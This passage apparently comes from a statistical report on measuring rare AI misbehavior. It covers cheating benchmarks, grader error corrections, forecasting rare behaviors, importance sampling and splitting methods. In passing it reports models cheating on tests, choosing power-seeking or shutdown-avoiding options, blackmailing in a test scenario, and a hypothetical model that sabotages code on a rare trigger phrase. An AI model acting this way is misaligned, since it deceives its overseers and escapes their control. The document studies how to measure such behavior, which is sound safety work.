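Gray Swan's researchers write the scenarios and keep them private so that developers can't train on them, but this makes it hard for outsiders to judge which population of tasks the scenarios represent. A second test shows how much the choice of scenarios matters. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench gives Opus 5.5 a cheating rate of 11%, compared with 75% for Gemini and 78% for Grok. Opus 5.5 again does much better than Grok, but its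 rate is almost three times as high as on Gray Swan's test. The next-best model on CheatBench, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, has a rate of 39%, so any OpenAI model it tested cheated at least that often. On Gray Swan's test, four OpenAI models had lower rates than Opus 5.5. The two organizations may have tested different versions, but a reversal this large is a reason not to treat either ranking as a ranking of cheating in general.

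## Errors made by the grader

A measured rate is a count of labels, and some labels are wrong. The intervals so far treat every label as correct. In practice, a grader (a person, a fixed rule or another language model) reads each run and decides whether it shows the behavior. The grader's *sensitivity* is the share of true cases it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of non-cases it correctly leaves unflagged. If the true rate is p, the measured rate q is

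q = p · sensitivity + (1 − p) · (1 − specificity).

False positives inflate the measured rate most when a behavior is rare. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of runs and the grader has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. In 10,000 runs there are about 10 true cases, and the grader flags 9 of them. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,990 runs, or about 100. The measured rate is therefore 1.09%, about eleven times the true rate. The 95% interval is 0.90% to 1.31%. With a million runs it would narrow to between 1.07% and 1.11%, but it would still be centered on 1.09% rather than the true 0.1%.

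The same grader underestimates the rates of common behaviors. It would measure a true rate of 96% as 86%, because it misses a tenth of the cases and there are few non-cases to flag by mistake. Missed cases and mistaken flags cancel out only at a true rate of about 9%.

Grader errors also shrink the measured difference between models. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows that a grader multiplies the true difference between two models' rates by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J. Here J is 0.89, so true rates of 0.1% and 0.2% become measured rates of 1.09% and 1.18%, and a doubling is measured as an 8% rise. Telling the two models apart would take about 222,000 runs per model, compared with 23,508 with a perfect grader.

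Collot and colleagues recommend choosing the grader with the highest J. In one of their examples, that means choosing a grader with 76% sensitivity and 85% specificity over one with 57% sensitivity and 92% specificity. This is good advice for moderately common behaviors, but specificity matters more for very rare ones. At a true rate of 0.1%, the grader with the lower J would need roughly a tenth fewer runs to detect the same difference, because it raises about half as many false alarms.

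### Correcting the rate

Solving the formula for p gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978, when Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it for screening tests:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / 0.89 recovers the true rate of 0.1%. But the result depends heavily on the specificity. If the tester believes the specificity is 99.1% instead of 99%, the corrected rate is 0.21%. At 98.9%, the corrected rate is slightly negative, and the tester would report it as zero.

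Testers estimate sensitivity and specificity by having people label a sample of runs that the grader has also labeled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include the uncertainty from this sample in the interval. Apart from some small-sample adjustments, their standard error is

√[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² · spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + p² · sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / J,

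where n is the number of graded runs, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of hand-labeled non-cases and cases. With 10,000 runs, 1,000 hand-labeled non-cases and 100 hand-labeled cases, the standard error is 0.37 percentage points. The 95% interval around the corrected rate of 0.1% therefore runs from zero to about 0.8%.

Almost all of that uncertainty comes from the specificity. Even with unlimited graded runs, the tester would need about 48,000 hand-labeled non-cases to push the lower limit above zero. Reading all 10,000 runs would take less work. Ten cases in 10,000 give an interval from 0.05% to 0.18%, if the readers make no mistakes.

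Lee and colleagues work out when the correction gives a better estimate than using the same hand labels to measure the rate directly. By their formula, it does so for the grader in the example when the true rate is between about 1.4% and 88%. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to be at least 85% for the correction to be better at even one true rate. None of seven language-model graders met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer, but GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

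In *prediction-powered inference*, people label a random sample of runs, and the tester subtracts the grader's average error in that sample from the measured rate. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that with large samples this gives a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction. A refined version gives the grader's labels less weight when they carry little information, and for rare behaviors they carry very little. In the example, with 10,000 runs labeled only by the grader and another 1,000 labeled by both the grader and people, the standard error is 0.097 points, compared with 0.100 for the hand labels alone.

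Prediction-powered inference also requires the behavior to be as common in the hand-labeled sample as in the test. Testers studying a rare behavior often add known cases from elsewhere, since a random sample of 1,000 runs would contain only about one case. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction still works with these added cases, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the hand-labeled sample as in the test.

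That condition can fail when a tester reuses one hand-labeled sample for several models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used Mistral Large to grade two models' answers to biology questions. Mistral Large's J was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for Gemma 3. In this test, correcting both models' scores with the same error rates could produce a confident estimate that the worse model was better.

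The same can happen with small differences in specificity. Suppose one model misbehaves in 0.5% of runs and another in 0.1%, but the second writes in a style that lowers the grader's specificity from 99% to 98%. If the tester corrects both rates assuming 99% specificity, the corrected rate is 0.5% for the first model and 1.2% for the second. Fiedler recommends labeling some runs from each model and reporting J for each before relying on a shared correction.

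Some decisions need only a yes or no, such as whether a failure rate is below a safety limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the limit into a flag rate, the share of runs the grader would flag if a model were exactly at the limit, then lowers this cutoff to allow for chance and for uncertainty about the grader. With a limit of 0.5% and 10,000 runs, a tester who knew the example grader's error rates exactly could pass any model with a flag rate below 1.25%. The model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would pass, since its flag rate is 1.09%. If the error rates are estimated from the 1,100 hand labels, the cutoff drops to 0.89% and the same model fails.

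Testers also have to take the right numbers from a published validation. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) compares an automated grader with human labels on 270 responses and gives a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6%. These are 10 and 26 errors divided by all 270 responses, but sensitivity should be calculated from the unsafe responses alone and specificity from the safe ones. The reported precision of 94.4% implies about 195 unsafe responses and 75 safe ones, so sensitivity and specificity were both about 87%. Anyone who read the 3.7% as a specificity of 96.3% would correct for far too few false positives.

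### Random errors and consistent bias

Grading the same runs again removes random errors but not consistent ones. Suppose the example grader's mistakes are independent each time it grades a run, and the tester counts a run only if the grader flags it twice. The false alarms fall from about 100 to 1, and about 8 of the 10 true cases remain. But if the grader always misreads the same kind of transcript, such as one where the model discusses sabotage and decides against it, the second grading flags the same 100 runs.

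Random errors can be frequent. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to choose the better of two answers, 50 times for each of 29 tasks. The answers were deliberately close in quality, which made the choice hard. On average, 13.6% of the choices differed from the grader's most common one. It took 11 repetitions for the majority choice to match the 50-run majority with 95% probability on average. The 50-run majority may itself be wrong, since it only shows which answer the grader usually chooses.

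Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found graders that were very consistent but inaccurate. Llama 3 8B scored 300 responses three times each on a 100-point scale and gave 97.3% of them the same score every time. Its scores averaged 23 points higher than those of nine human raters and correlated with them at only 0.28, while the humans agreed closely with one another. The grader was small and the responses came from a very weak model, so the size of the bias may not carry over to current graders.

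Adding other graders helps only if they make different mistakes. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had three leading language models and 151 people rate how verbose various models were. The language models' ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, while the human ratings correlated with it at 0.44. If all three graders treat length as verbosity, their ratings will agree with one another but not with people's.

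### Two graders on the same responses

Larsen had a second grader, Llama 3.1 70B, label the responses of two of his four models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table compares the second grader's labels with those of Claude 3.5 Haiku on 35,005 responses.

| Llama's label | Haiku: refusal | Haiku: partial compliance | Haiku: full compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 27,933 | 1,580 | 940 |
| Partial compliance | 197 | 1,842 | 558 |
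| Full compliance | 6 | 532 | 1,417 |

The graders gave the same label to 89.1% of responses. Much of this agreement would occur by chance, because Llama labeled 87% of responses as refusals and Haiku 80%. If each had assigned its labels at random in its own proportions, they would still have agreed on 71%. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the graders covered:

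kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here it is (0.891 − 0.712) / (1 − 0.712) = 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The graders agreed much less about full compliance, the label that matters most for safety. At least one of them gave this label to 3,453 responses, but both gave it to only 1,417, or 41%. The full-compliance rate was 5.6% by Llama's labels and 8.3% by Haiku's. Haiku labeled 940 responses as full compliance that Llama labeled as refusals, while the reverse happened only six times. This suggests that the graders consistently differ in what they count as full compliance. Larsen had no human labels to show which grader was more accurate.

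The choice of grader also changed the measured instability. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests whose labels differed across 20 runs was 32% with the Llama grader and 27.3% with Haiku. When Larsen kept only responses that both graders labeled the same way, the share for the two models together fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. He warns against treating this drop as a measure of grading noise. The filter keeps errors that both graders make, and it removes borderline responses where the model's behavior may really have varied. It also leaves fewer runs per request, and so fewer chances to see a difference.

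Kappa is a poor substitute for sensitivity and specificity. As Collot and colleagues point out, it measures agreement instead of accuracy and falls when one label is rare. The kappa between perfect labels and the example grader, which has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, is 0.89 if half the runs show the behavior and 0.15 if 0.1% do.

### Reading the flagged runs

For rare behaviors, the most practical remedy is to have people read every flagged run and a random sample of the unflagged ones. In the example, they would read 109 flagged runs, confirm 9 and discard 100, which would take about nine hours at five minutes per run. This removes the false alarms without needing to estimate the grader's specificity.

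*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows how much a grader's errors can change a result. People read 6,642 responses to attempted attacks on models, all of which an automated grader had flagged as harmful, and judged only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses.) Some attacks try up to 10,000 variations of a request and keep the response that a grader rates as most harmful. Even a grader with 99% specificity has a 63% chance of wrongly flagging at least one of 100 harmless responses, so such an attack can be counted as a success without producing anything harmful.

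The researchers did not label unflagged responses because nearly all would have been harmless. This saved a lot of work, but it left the grader's misses uncounted, so the number of confirmed cases is only a lower bound on the true number. In the example, a random sample of the 9,891 unflagged runs would probably not contain the one missed case. If it doesn't, the rule of three gives an upper bound on how many cases the grader missed.

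| Unflagged runs read, with no case found | Upper bound on the share of the 10,000 runs with the behavior | Total reading time, including flagged runs |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.1% | 34 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 92 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.2% | 259 hours |

A tester can reduce misses by making the grader flag runs more readily. With 99% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the grader would miss 1% of true cases and flag about 509 runs, which would take 42 hours to read. If the grader gives scores, the tester can also read a larger share of the runs just below the threshold, as long as the estimate weights each group by its size.

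Human readers also make mistakes. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, the two experts who labeled the responses agreed with a kappa of 0.69. A reader with 99% specificity who reads 3,000 harmless runs will wrongly report about 30 of them, so a second person should check any case found among the unflagged runs before it counts toward the rate.

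## Behaviors too rare to count

Reading flagged runs by hand helps only if the test contains some real cases. A behavior with a probability of one in a million per use has a 63% chance of occurring at least once in a million independent uses, but only a 0.3% chance in a test of 3,000 runs. If the test finds no cases, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1%, a thousand times the true rate. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-million behavior would occur about 2,500 times a day.

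Many prompts seem to have a small but non-zero rate of harmful responses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open models. When Llama 3.1 8B gave one response per request at temperature 0, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. With 10,000 responses per request at temperature 1, 74.0% got at least one. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The true shares are probably somewhat lower, because a request counted even if the automated grader wrongly flagged only one of its 10,000 responses.

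Few testers can do millions of runs. They can instead extrapolate from prompts that produce the behavior more often, or make the behavior more frequent and correct for the increase afterwards.

### Extrapolating from the highest rates

Some prompts come closer to producing a behavior than others, even if no run in a test shows it. A large deployment will also include prompts with higher rates than any in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast those rates in five steps, using "query" for a single prompt:

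1. Estimate the scenario rate p of each query in a test set.
2. Convert each rate into a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with p but has no upper or lower limit.
3. For each of the ten highest scores, find the share of queries that score at least as high, which statisticians call the survival probability. With 1,000 queries, these shares run from 0.1% to 1%.
4. Fit a straight line, log(share) = a · score + b, where a is negative.
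5. For a deployment of n queries, set the share to 1/n, read the score off the line and convert it back into a rate.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have rates of at least one in a million and the top 0.1% have rates of at least one in 10,000. If the ten points lie on a straight line, −log p falls by a third each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

| Number of queries | Highest rate to expect |
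|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% (from the test) |
| 1,000 | 0.01% (from the test) |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

The highest rate for any query in the test was 0.01%, but the tester should expect a million queries to include one that produces the behavior about once in 15 attempts.

Extreme value theory, which statisticians also use to predict floods, gives a reason to expect a straight line. One of its central theorems concerns the maximum of many independent draws. If the maximum, suitably rescaled, settles into a stable distribution at all, that distribution belongs to one of three families. One is the Gumbel family, for which the chance of exceeding x is

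1 − exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/β)) ≈ exp(−(x − μ)/β) for large x,

where μ and β set the distribution's location and spread. The logarithm of the right-hand side is −(x − μ)/β, a straight line in x.

The theorem doesn't establish which family applies. Jones and colleagues motivate the Gumbel choice by comparing trying more queries to training, where the logarithm of a model's prediction error falls steadily with the logarithm of computing power. The analogy is plausible but isn't a proof. Even the right family doesn't guarantee a straight line over the range a tester needs. Maxima of normally distributed scores also approach a Gumbel distribution, but their log survival curve keeps bending downward, so a straight line would forecast rates that are too high.

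The fitted line yields three measures of risk:

- *Worst-query risk* is the highest scenario rate among the n queries. In the example, it is 1.7% for 100,000 queries.
- *Behavior frequency* is the share of queries whose scenario rate exceeds a chosen threshold. In the example, about one query in 51,000 has a rate above 1%.
- *Aggregate risk* is the probability of at least one occurrence if the model answers each query once, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

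Aggregate risk can be high even if no single query is dangerous. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behavior, the worst-query risk is one in a million, but the aggregate risk, the chance that at least one query produces it, is 63%. To forecast aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues simulate deployments, taking most rates from the test results and the highest ones from the fitted line.

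### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments tested whether models would reveal dangerous information about ten chemical and nine biological topics. A language model wrote 100,000 queries on each topic. To save computing, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence after each query instead of sampling responses. They then used 100 to 1,000 evaluation queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 deployment queries. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model behind each.

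Their baseline assumed that the scores of all queries follow a normal distribution, so it extrapolated from the average query, while the line uses only the ten highest scores. The table gives each method's average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
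| Behavior frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. They were within a factor of ten in 72% of cases, so the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Increasing the number of evaluation queries to 1,000 reduced the average error to between 1.2 and 1.5 orders of magnitude.

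The line underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they make a model look safer than it is. But even a perfectly accurate line would underestimate the risk in about 63% of cases, because it predicts the rate that one query in n exceeds, and the chance that at least one of n queries exceeds that rate is about 63%. The 34% figure therefore suggests that the fitted lines tended to run too high.

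The probability of one fixed sentence is only a stand-in for the risk, because a model can give the same information in many other words. Angell and colleagues describe this reliance on a handcrafted output as a limitation. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on real responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, counting a response as harmful if it contained a key term. They sampled 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries, or 500 when fewer than ten queries had produced the behavior. Forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. But these rates were much higher than those in the main experiments, because 500 responses are too few to measure a rate far below 0.2%. If a behavior never appears in the test and the tester can't calculate its probability directly, the tester can't make a forecast, because the method fits a line to ten scores.

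Another experiment measured misaligned actions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, for assistants in fields such as medicine and sales. Each assistant then answered two-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. In one question, the assistant could either analyze data for a government agency's existing policies or write new policies itself. The scenario rate was the probability that the assistant would choose the misaligned option.

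Across all these questions, forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. The errors rose to 14 and 18 points, respectively, on questions where no system prompt in the evaluation set had made the misaligned option the more likely one. Developers most need a forecast in these cases. For the share of system prompts that would make the model prefer the misaligned option, the average error was about one order of magnitude, compared with four for the baseline. When the researchers combined the answers to ten questions into one score, the line forecast worst-query risk little or no better than the baseline. They caution that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

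### Making the behavior more common

*Importance sampling* makes a rare behavior frequent and then corrects for the change. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, introduced the problem of estimating very low probabilities for language models and tested this method on it. The tester samples from an altered distribution q instead of the original distribution p. Each occurrence then counts as p(x)/q(x) of an occurrence, where x is the sampled prompt or response:

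rate = average over samples from q of [p(x)/q(x) if the behavior occurs, 0 otherwise].

Suppose a model deletes a database in one run in a million, and an altered version does so in one run in ten. If every deletion is 100,000 times as likely under the altered model, each one counts as 0.00001 of a deletion. In 1,000 runs, the altered model will produce about 100 deletions, whose weights add up to 0.001. Dividing by 1,000 runs gives the original model's rate of one in a million. The relative standard error is about 9%, and getting the same precision by running the original model would take 111 million runs.

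The correction works less well if the alteration makes some forms of the behavior common but not others. Suppose the original model deletes files through a script in one run in two million and through a mistaken command equally often. The altered model uses the script in 10% of runs but issues the mistaken command in only one run in ten million. Almost every test of 1,000 runs will miss the mistaken command and estimate half the true rate, with an interval that looks narrow. In about one test in 10,000, the mistaken command will occur, count as 5 occurrences and raise the estimate to about 0.5%, which is 5,000 times the true rate. These rare overestimates make the average over endless tests correct.

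Wu and Hilton applied the method to prompts. They gave tiny models of one to four layers random strings of tokens, such as fragments of Python code, and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's most likely next token. The true probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, which they checked with about 4.3 billion random prompts per model and type of prompt. Each method was limited to 65,536 runs. Importance sampling more often drew input tokens that made the target token more likely.

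"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares importance sampling with *activation extrapolation*, which fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activations on ordinary prompts and uses it to calculate how often the model would produce the target behavior. Activation extrapolation doesn't require finding a prompt that triggers the behavior. Both methods outperformed ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was generally the more accurate of the two.

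Angell and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and altered the model that writes the response. They made harmful responses more common by taking the difference between a model's average internal activations on safe and unsafe examples and adding it back during generation. To keep the corrections from varying too much, they could mix in the original model's token probabilities or switch back to the original model partway through a response. The estimates matched direct counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Rates of around one in 10,000 could be estimated from 500 samples, although 500 ordinary runs would have only a 5% chance of containing even one case. The method also worked for false claims and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user).

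The researchers checked these estimates against direct counts from 10,000 responses per request, leaving out requests where the count was zero. The comparison therefore supports estimates down to about one in 10,000. Some published estimates are far lower, and one is five in a trillion.

Much rarer events can be measured if they are simple. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train an altered copy of the model to produce the event while limiting how far it departs from the original. They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on GPT-2 and a small Gemma 2 model. The events easiest to verify depend on whether particular tokens appear in the output. For those events, at rates below one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even with training included. With 128 samples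 per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of repeated estimates of such rates were typically within a factor of about 16.

Statistical physicists have long studied rare events such as sudden changes of state in a material. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapt the physicists' methods to text. The software cuts a response at some point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that favors unusual scores. Repeating this with stronger and weaker versions of the rule, then correcting for the bias each one introduces, gives the probability of each score.

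Yang and colleagues tested the method on a model with eight million parameters, trained on children's stories. They measured how often it wrote text that was hard to read, and how often its stories were unusually probable or improbable. The method failed to find any events rarer than about one in 100,000. The researchers suggest that small edits to a text rarely turn it into a completely different kind of text.

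Importance sampling can also measure ordinary mistakes. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a method that learns which kinds of questions a model tends to get wrong and samples those more often. The method estimated error rates between roughly 0.01% and 0.1% with relative standard errors of about 1%. Among models that scored above 99.9%, estimated failure rates differed by up to a factor of 2.4.

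### One in a million in six steps

*Multilevel splitting* replaces one tiny probability with several moderate ones. Suppose one prompt in a million makes a model write more than 20,000 tokens. A tester can estimate this rate as follows:

1. Run 1,000 random prompts and find the length that the longest tenth of the replies exceed, say 400 tokens.
2. Keep those 100 prompts and make 900 slightly changed versions of them. If a changed prompt gives a reply of 400 tokens or fewer, keep the earlier prompt instead.
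3. Find the length that a tenth of this new set exceed, say 700 tokens, and repeat.
4. Stop when the threshold reaches 20,000 tokens.

If a tenth of the prompts pass at each of six steps, the estimate is

P(over 20,000) = P(over 400) × P(over 700, given over 400) × … = 0.1⁶,

or one in a million. The whole procedure takes 1,000 + 5 × 900 = 5,500 runs. If the results at each step were independent, the relative standard error would be about 23%, which direct sampling could match only with 18.5 million runs. The real error is larger because changed versions of a prompt resemble one another.

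Splitting needs a score that shows progress towards the behavior. Length is ideal when the behavior is writing a very long reply, since a reply has to pass 10,000 tokens on its way to 20,000. Deleting a database has no similarly obvious score, and selecting the runs that look most suspicious could discard those that would have led to a deletion. The perfect score would be the probability that an unfinished run ends in the behavior, but Yang and colleagues point out that at the start of the run this probability is the rate the tester is trying to estimate.

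Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply splitting to a model's internal activations instead of its prompts. At each step, their method keeps the activations that come closest to producing a target token and varies them. They use the same task as Wu and Hilton, with tiny models and single-token targets. Importance sampling often finds no prompt that triggers the rarest targets and returns an estimate of zero. Splitting reduces these failures, but the varied activations follow a distribution fitted to ordinary activations, which may not match the true distribution in the tail.

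Which method scored best depended on how heavily the scoring penalized underestimates relative to overestimates. When the two counted about equally, splitting beat the best activation-extrapolation method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, activation extrapolation could score better because its estimates tend to be too high.

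Liu and colleagues split unfinished responses into weighted copies. Suppose 1,000 half-written stories each have a weight of 0.001, and ten of them, with a combined weight of 0.01, are becoming toxic. The software might continue 500 copies of those ten, each with a weight of 0.00002, and 500 copies of the other 990, each with a weight of 0.00198. If five copies of the stories that were becoming toxic meet the definition of a rare event, and no other copies do, the estimated rate is 5 × 0.00002, or one in 10,000.

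All the text comes from the original model, so the tester doesn't need to train or alter a second one. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, however the software groups the unfinished responses, though bad grouping makes it less precise. They group responses by the model's internal activations, which can indicate early whether a response will be unsafe. If the tester later changes the definition of the behavior, the same responses still give an unbiased estimate.

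### Models available only through an interface

Most of these methods require a model's weights, activations or token probabilities, which companies often don't share. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a form of splitting that needs only prompts and responses. It measures two behaviors, extremely long output and almost complete repetition, which both waste computing power.

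RareTrap draws 200 random numbers and converts them into a 40-token prompt, using the vocabulary of a second, openly available model. A small change to the numbers changes some of the tokens, which gives the variations that splitting needs. The procedure does not ensure that the tokens form a sentence. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

With Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, followed by the target of 20,000. A tenth of the prompts passed at each of the first three thresholds, and about 335 of the last 1,000 passed the target. The estimated rate was therefore 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 0.03%, from 3,700 runs. For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, it was 1.3%. In nearly all of GPT-5.4's overlong responses, hidden reasoning used up the whole allowance, so the user would have seen no answer.

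In four settings where Eshra and colleagues also sampled directly, RareTrap's average estimate fell inside the resulting 95% interval. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities in that comparison. Many of the behaviors weren't rare. In 16 of 40 tests on open models, at least a tenth of the first 200 prompts produced the behavior.

The results depend heavily on which model supplies the vocabulary. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B wrote more than 20,000 tokens for 54.5% of prompts built from its own vocabulary and 0.9% of prompts built from the vocabulary of a small Qwen model. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe their results as controlled reference measures, not as estimates of how often the behavior occurs in actual use.

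### From rare outputs to rare misconduct

Few of these studies measured misconduct by a model acting on its own.

| Study | What it measured |
|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | A fixed harmful sentence, key terms, multiple-choice answers |
| Wu and Hilton; Parulekar and Liu | A single next token |
| Dorman and colleagues | Hard-to-read or unusually probable or improbable stories |
| Yang and colleagues | Particular tokens and other properties of a text |
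| Angell and colleagues | Harmful answers, sycophancy, false claims |
| Liu and colleagues | Toxic stories and other unsafe responses |
| *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* | Wrong answers on easy benchmarks |
| Eshra and colleagues | Overlong and repetitive output |

Outsiders with limited access to a model can use the Jones method with repeated sampling, but only for behaviors that already show up in the test. RareTrap works on any model that accepts prompts, but it needs a graded score. For sabotage or deception, a grader would have to supply that score, and when the behavior is very rare, the grader's false alarms could far outnumber the real cases.

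Forecasts also fail if the worst prompts differ in kind from those in the test. Suppose a model sabotages code only when a query contains a particular phrase, which happens once in ten million queries. A test of 1,000 queries will almost certainly not include the phrase, so the ten highest scores will reflect only the model's ordinary behavior, and a straight line fitted to them can't predict the sabotage. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in use would cover six. Their forecasts also lack uncertainty intervals.

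The choice of prompts can matter more than the precision of the estimate. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safety training. The worst rewording of a question about spreading xenophobia raised Qwen 2.5's estimated rate of harmful responses from 0.02% to 45%. They then used 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst rates among the rest, with good results. The random split probably put rewordings of the same request in both groups, so the result mainly tests predictions for new wordings of familiar requests. Test prompts that resemble real conversations, like those in OpenAI's deployment simulation, reduce the mismatch between testing and real use, but attackers will still look for prompts that nobody has tried.

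Even a correct rate per use can give the wrong risk for a deployment. The 63% at the start of this section assumes that uses are independent. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that an agent's tasks are not independent when memory or tools link one to the next. If an agent saves a bad instruction and follows it in its next 100 tasks, failures come in groups of 100. At the same average rate of one failure per million tasks, the chance of any failure in a million tasks drops from 63% to about 1%, but there would be 100 failures instead of one when it happens.

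Long runs are also a problem for importance sampling, because the correction for a response is the product of the corrections for all its tokens. If the altered model makes each token just 1% more likely than the original, the correction is a factor of about 20 after 300 tokens and about nine trillion after 3,000. Angell and colleagues limited their experiments to single responses from models that don't reason before answering. Yang and colleagues were motivated by agents but tested small models. Splitting unfinished agent runs avoids these corrections, but the tester would have to copy the files, tools and simulated users along with the text.

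None of these studies compared its estimates with direct counts on long agent runs. A first comparison could use a behavior with a rate of about 0.1%, for which 100,000 ordinary runs would yield about 100 cases. At ten minutes each, the runs would take a week on 100 machines.

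## Whether a rate holds when the measurement is repeated

Two measurements of the same model a month apart will rarely give exactly the same rate. Part of the difference is chance, and its likely size is easy to calculate. If the true rate p stays the same and each measurement has n independent runs, the two results will differ by less than

1.96 · √[2p(1 − p)/n]

in about 95% of cases. For a rate of 1.2%, that is 3.0 percentage points with 100 runs and about 1 point with 1,000. A bigger difference suggests that something else has changed, such as the model, its instructions or the grader.

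### The reliability coefficient

The reliability coefficient describes how well a test distinguishes the models in a particular group:

reliability = variance between models / (variance between models + error variance).

The variance between models is the variance of their true rates. With n runs per model in one scenario, the error variance is the average of p(1 − p)/n across the models, where p is each model's true rate.

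Suppose the true rates average 1.2%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The variance between models is then 0.01² = 0.0001, and the average of p(1 − p) is 0.012 − 0.012² − 0.01² = 0.01176. With 100 runs per model, the error variance is 0.0001176, and the reliability is

0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.0001176) = 0.46.

Test-retest reliability rises from 0.46 to 0.89 with 1,000 runs per model. By the usual thresholds for psychological tests, 0.46 is unacceptable and 0.89 is good. Testers don't know the true rates, but they can estimate how much those rates vary between models by subtracting the error variance from the variance of the measured rates.

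The reliability coefficient depends on the group of models as much as on the test. Anthropic also ran its blackmail scenario 100 times per model, but the measured rates of its 16 models ranged from 0% to 96%, which gives a reliability of about 0.99. If Anthropic had tested only the four models at 79% or 80%, the estimated reliability would have been zero.

A test can have a low reliability coefficient even when every retest agrees closely. Suppose a group of models has true rates that average 0.05%, with a standard deviation of 0.03 percentage points. With 1,000 runs per model, the reliability is only 0.15. But most tests would record either no occurrences or one, and two tests of the same model would usually agree to within 0.1 percentage points. The results could show that all the models' rates are below 1%, but they couldn't be used to rank the models.

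Test and retest results can also correlate highly even when the rates have changed a lot. If three models have rates of 1%, 2% and 4% in March and 2%, 4% and 8% in June, the two sets of results correlate perfectly although every rate has doubled. Testers should therefore report the change in each model's rate, in percentage points, along with the correlation coefficient.

### Personality questionnaires given to models

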